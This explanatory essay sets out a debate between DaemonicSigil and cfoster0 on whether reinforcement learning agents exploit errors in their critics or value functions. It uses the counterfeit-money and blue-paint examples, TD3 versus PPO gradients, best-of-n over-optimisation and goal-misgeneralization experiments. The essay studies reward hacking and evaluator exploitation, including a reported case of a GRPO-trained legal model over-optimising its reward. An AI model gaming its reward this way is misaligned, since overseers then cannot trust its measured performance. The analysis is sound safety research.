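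cfoster0 asks why the agent would think about Liemonds at all. Training has reinforced the steps that led to diamonds, such as studying how they form or asking a jeweller, but not the different steps needed to make Liemonds. An agent that can reflect on its own planning would also avoid methods that tend to fool it, just as a sensible person wouldn't pay someone to write the most convincing plan possible.

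DaemonicSigil distinguishes two ways an agent might "fool" itself into thinking it has a million dollars. If it considers tampering with its own mind, it can reflect on the plan and reject it, because its present value function gives a low value to a future with no money. Reflection doesn't help if the value function rates counterfeit notes as highly as real ones, because the agent then sees nothing wrong with printing them. cfoster0 replies that a plan generator trained on earning real money would still tend to propose ways of earning real money. DaemonicSigil thinks the generator would generalise to counterfeiting, since an agent that can think of opening a printing shop can also think of printing banknotes.

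DaemonicSigil and cfoster0 also disagree about whether training would remove a general tendency to try tricks. DaemonicSigil supposes that the agent finds a new flaw in its value function about every 100 steps and that human labels take about 50 steps to correct it. Until the flaw is corrected, training reinforces the trick that exploits it. The correction changes only the value function, so the tendency never receives negative feedback. cfoster0 argues that a tendency that gains nothing overall would lose influence to those that keep earning reward. The outcome depends on how the agent is trained. An actor that learns from observed returns does get negative feedback, because a trick that earns less than usual has a negative advantage.

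The clearest disagreement is about actor-critic agents. cfoster0 argues that an actor responds to the current state with tendencies that past feedback strengthened, rather than consulting an internal copy of the critic about every possible plan. If no state with counterfeit money occurred in training, the critic never gave feedback on one, even if it would have rated such a state highly.

DaemonicSigil replies that the gradients that train the actor carry a lot of information about the critic, including its weaknesses. If the critic overvalues blue diamonds, the gradients are steeper for actions that obtain them. The actor would then develop many internal features related to blueness. In a new environment with a bucket of blue paint, it might well paint its diamonds blue.

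### What a gradient reveals

The two positions fit different kinds of algorithm, and *Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution* (2024) describes both. A basic policy gradient method updates at the end of an episode, using the rewards it actually received, and then discards the samples. TD3 instead computes how its critics' estimates would change if the action changed slightly, and passes this gradient back into the actor.

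Suppose an action consists of two numbers, the quantity of diamonds d and the amount of blue paint b. Paint adds nothing, so the true value is d, but the critic's estimate is

Q̂ = d + 0.5b

The critic's error changes the actor before the actor has used any paint. The gradient of Q̂ is 1 with respect to diamonds and 0.5 with respect to paint, so if the actor can adjust the two amounts directly, each update adds half as much paint as diamonds.

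An actor trained on sampled returns changes instead in the direction

(R − B) ∇ log π(a|s)

where R is the observed return, B is a baseline that doesn't depend on the action, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. If the actor tries random amounts of paint, R doesn't depend on them, so their effects average out and the typical amount stays the same. If paint costs anything, the actor learns to use less.

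PPO lies in between. Its advantages usually include the critic's estimate for the next state, so an overvalued state can mislead the actor, but only after the agent has reached it. This matches cfoster0's account, while DaemonicSigil's account matches TD3. They disagree partly because cfoster0 uses "actor-critic" for a family close to PPO, while DaemonicSigil uses it for methods in which gradients flow from the critic into the actor.

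The equation alone does not explain the blue-paint story. TD3 computes the gradient for one action at a time, in states from its stored experience, but fetching a bucket takes many actions. The gradient favours the first of these only if bootstrapping has already carried the overestimate back to it, or if the actor has learned a preference for blue that carries over to new situations.

### Three designs compared

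The table sets out what each participant predicts.

| Design | DaemonicSigil | cfoster0 |
|---|---|---|
| Search over all plans | Finds and exploits the evaluator's errors | Also finds them, but capable agents will not plan this way |
| Actor trained through the critic's gradient | Absorbs the critic's flaws and probably uses them in new situations | Learns what feedback reinforced and doesn't aim at high estimates |
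| Actor trained on sampled returns | Can fail in other ways, but learns far less about the critic's flaws | Much the same as an actor trained through the gradient |

DaemonicSigil describes an agent that picks a whole future history h with probability proportional to exp(U(h)/T), where a small T makes it strongly favour high scores. This resembles the improved policy in the 15-by-15 gridworld, but without a behaviour policy to keep the agent near familiar actions. cfoster0 agrees that U would have to be robust for such an agent, but objects that this is a poor way to plan because the agent wastes effort on options that can fool it. DaemonicSigil replies that efficient approximations exist, and that an agent with a better model of the world should find misleading plans as readily as good ones.

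Experiments have tested only much narrower searches than planning in an open-ended world, where the evaluator's errors could be much larger. When best-of-n selection uses a learned reward model, the true score eventually falls as n grows, so a wide enough search does reach the errors. But AlphaZero's search improves its play despite an inaccurate value function, partly because the search uses the exact rules of the game.

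A narrower search can also work well for an offline agent. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) use best-of-M selection, in which a critic chooses among actions proposed by a frozen imitation policy. This is close to the kind of planning that cfoster0 recommends. With a critic trained by implicit Q-learning, average success on 30 goal-directed tasks was 68.49 per cent, compared with 47.89 per cent for joint training. A plain Q-learning critic, which has no protection against unsupported actions, did even better in most environments. The researchers warn that considering more candidates also increases exposure to the critic's ranking errors.

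There is fairly strong evidence that an actor trained through a critic adapts to that critic's errors. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used an independent critic to show that an offline policy had adapted to the errors of the particular critic that trained it. The policy had never acted in the environment during training, so feedback on its own visits cannot explain the adaptation.

To measure how far actors drift, Lin and colleagues started three actors from the same point and defined a region meant to cover 95 per cent of an imitation policy's actions. After further training, 6.8 per cent of the imitation actor's actions fell outside the region. The share was 16.8 per cent for an actor trained through the critic's gradient with an imitation penalty, and 31.3 per cent for one trained by weighted imitation. For these two actors, the critic assigned higher values to actions outside the region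 than to those inside.

The larger drift under weighted imitation doesn't fit well with DaemonicSigil's explanation, because that method gives the actor only a weight for each action and no information about how the critic's estimate changes for nearby actions. The figures show that an actor can move towards actions its critic rates highly without using the critic's gradients. They don't show that gradients give the actor less information than weights do, because the penalty may have limited how far the gradient-trained actor moved.

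An actor that drifts from the imitation policy does not necessarily perform worse. The researchers did not measure the true values of the actions outside the region, and some may have been good. When they varied the strength of conservative Q-learning on a two-cube task, the actor stayed closest to the imitation policy at a strength of 2 but succeeded most often at a strength of 10.

Gradients are also useful, as Park and colleagues found. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) reports that its gradient-based method clearly outperforms weighted imitation and selection among samples. Zhou and colleagues found that their gradient guidance worked much better with a critic trained on actions sampled from the policy than with one trained only on recorded actions. However, they assume a reasonably accurate critic and leave open how to make the method robust to a noisy one. If DaemonicSigil is right, the usefulness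 of gradients will draw designers towards the method that most exposes an agent to its critic's flaws.

DaemonicSigil expects an actor trained on sampled returns to be safer, but doubts that this design could ever produce a very capable agent, because it is noisy and needs so much data. That doubt looks weaker now that GRPO, which uses sampled rewards and no critic, has trained prominent reasoning models. DaemonicSigil also set language models aside because they only predicted text and had no planning module. Reinforcement learning has since become a common part of their training, so the argument now applies to them too. An actor without a critic can still exploit its reward, as happened with the legal-reasoning model that GRPO over-optimised.

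*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which also used CoinRun, provides the most direct evidence on whether an actor pursues the states its critic rates highly. The researchers trained agents with PPO, then examined the actor and the critic separately in changed levels. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall at the end of the level. An actor that pursued the states its critic rated highly would have stayed at the wall, or returned after passing through it, but this one did not. The researchers describe what the actor had learned as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

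This supports cfoster0's claim that an actor doesn't simply aim at high estimates. That doesn't make the actor safe, because it still failed at the task, but differently from its critic. The experiment used PPO, the kind of algorithm for which DaemonicSigil's argument is weakest, and the agent was far too simple to reason about its critic.

None of these experiments tests the blue-paint prediction. To test it directly, researchers could give a critic a known flaw, such as overvaluing blue objects, and train two actors in a world without paint, one through the critic's gradient and one on sampled returns. They would then put both actors in a new world with a bucket of paint. DaemonicSigil's account predicts that the actor trained through the gradient would use the paint much more often, while cfoster0's predicts little difference.
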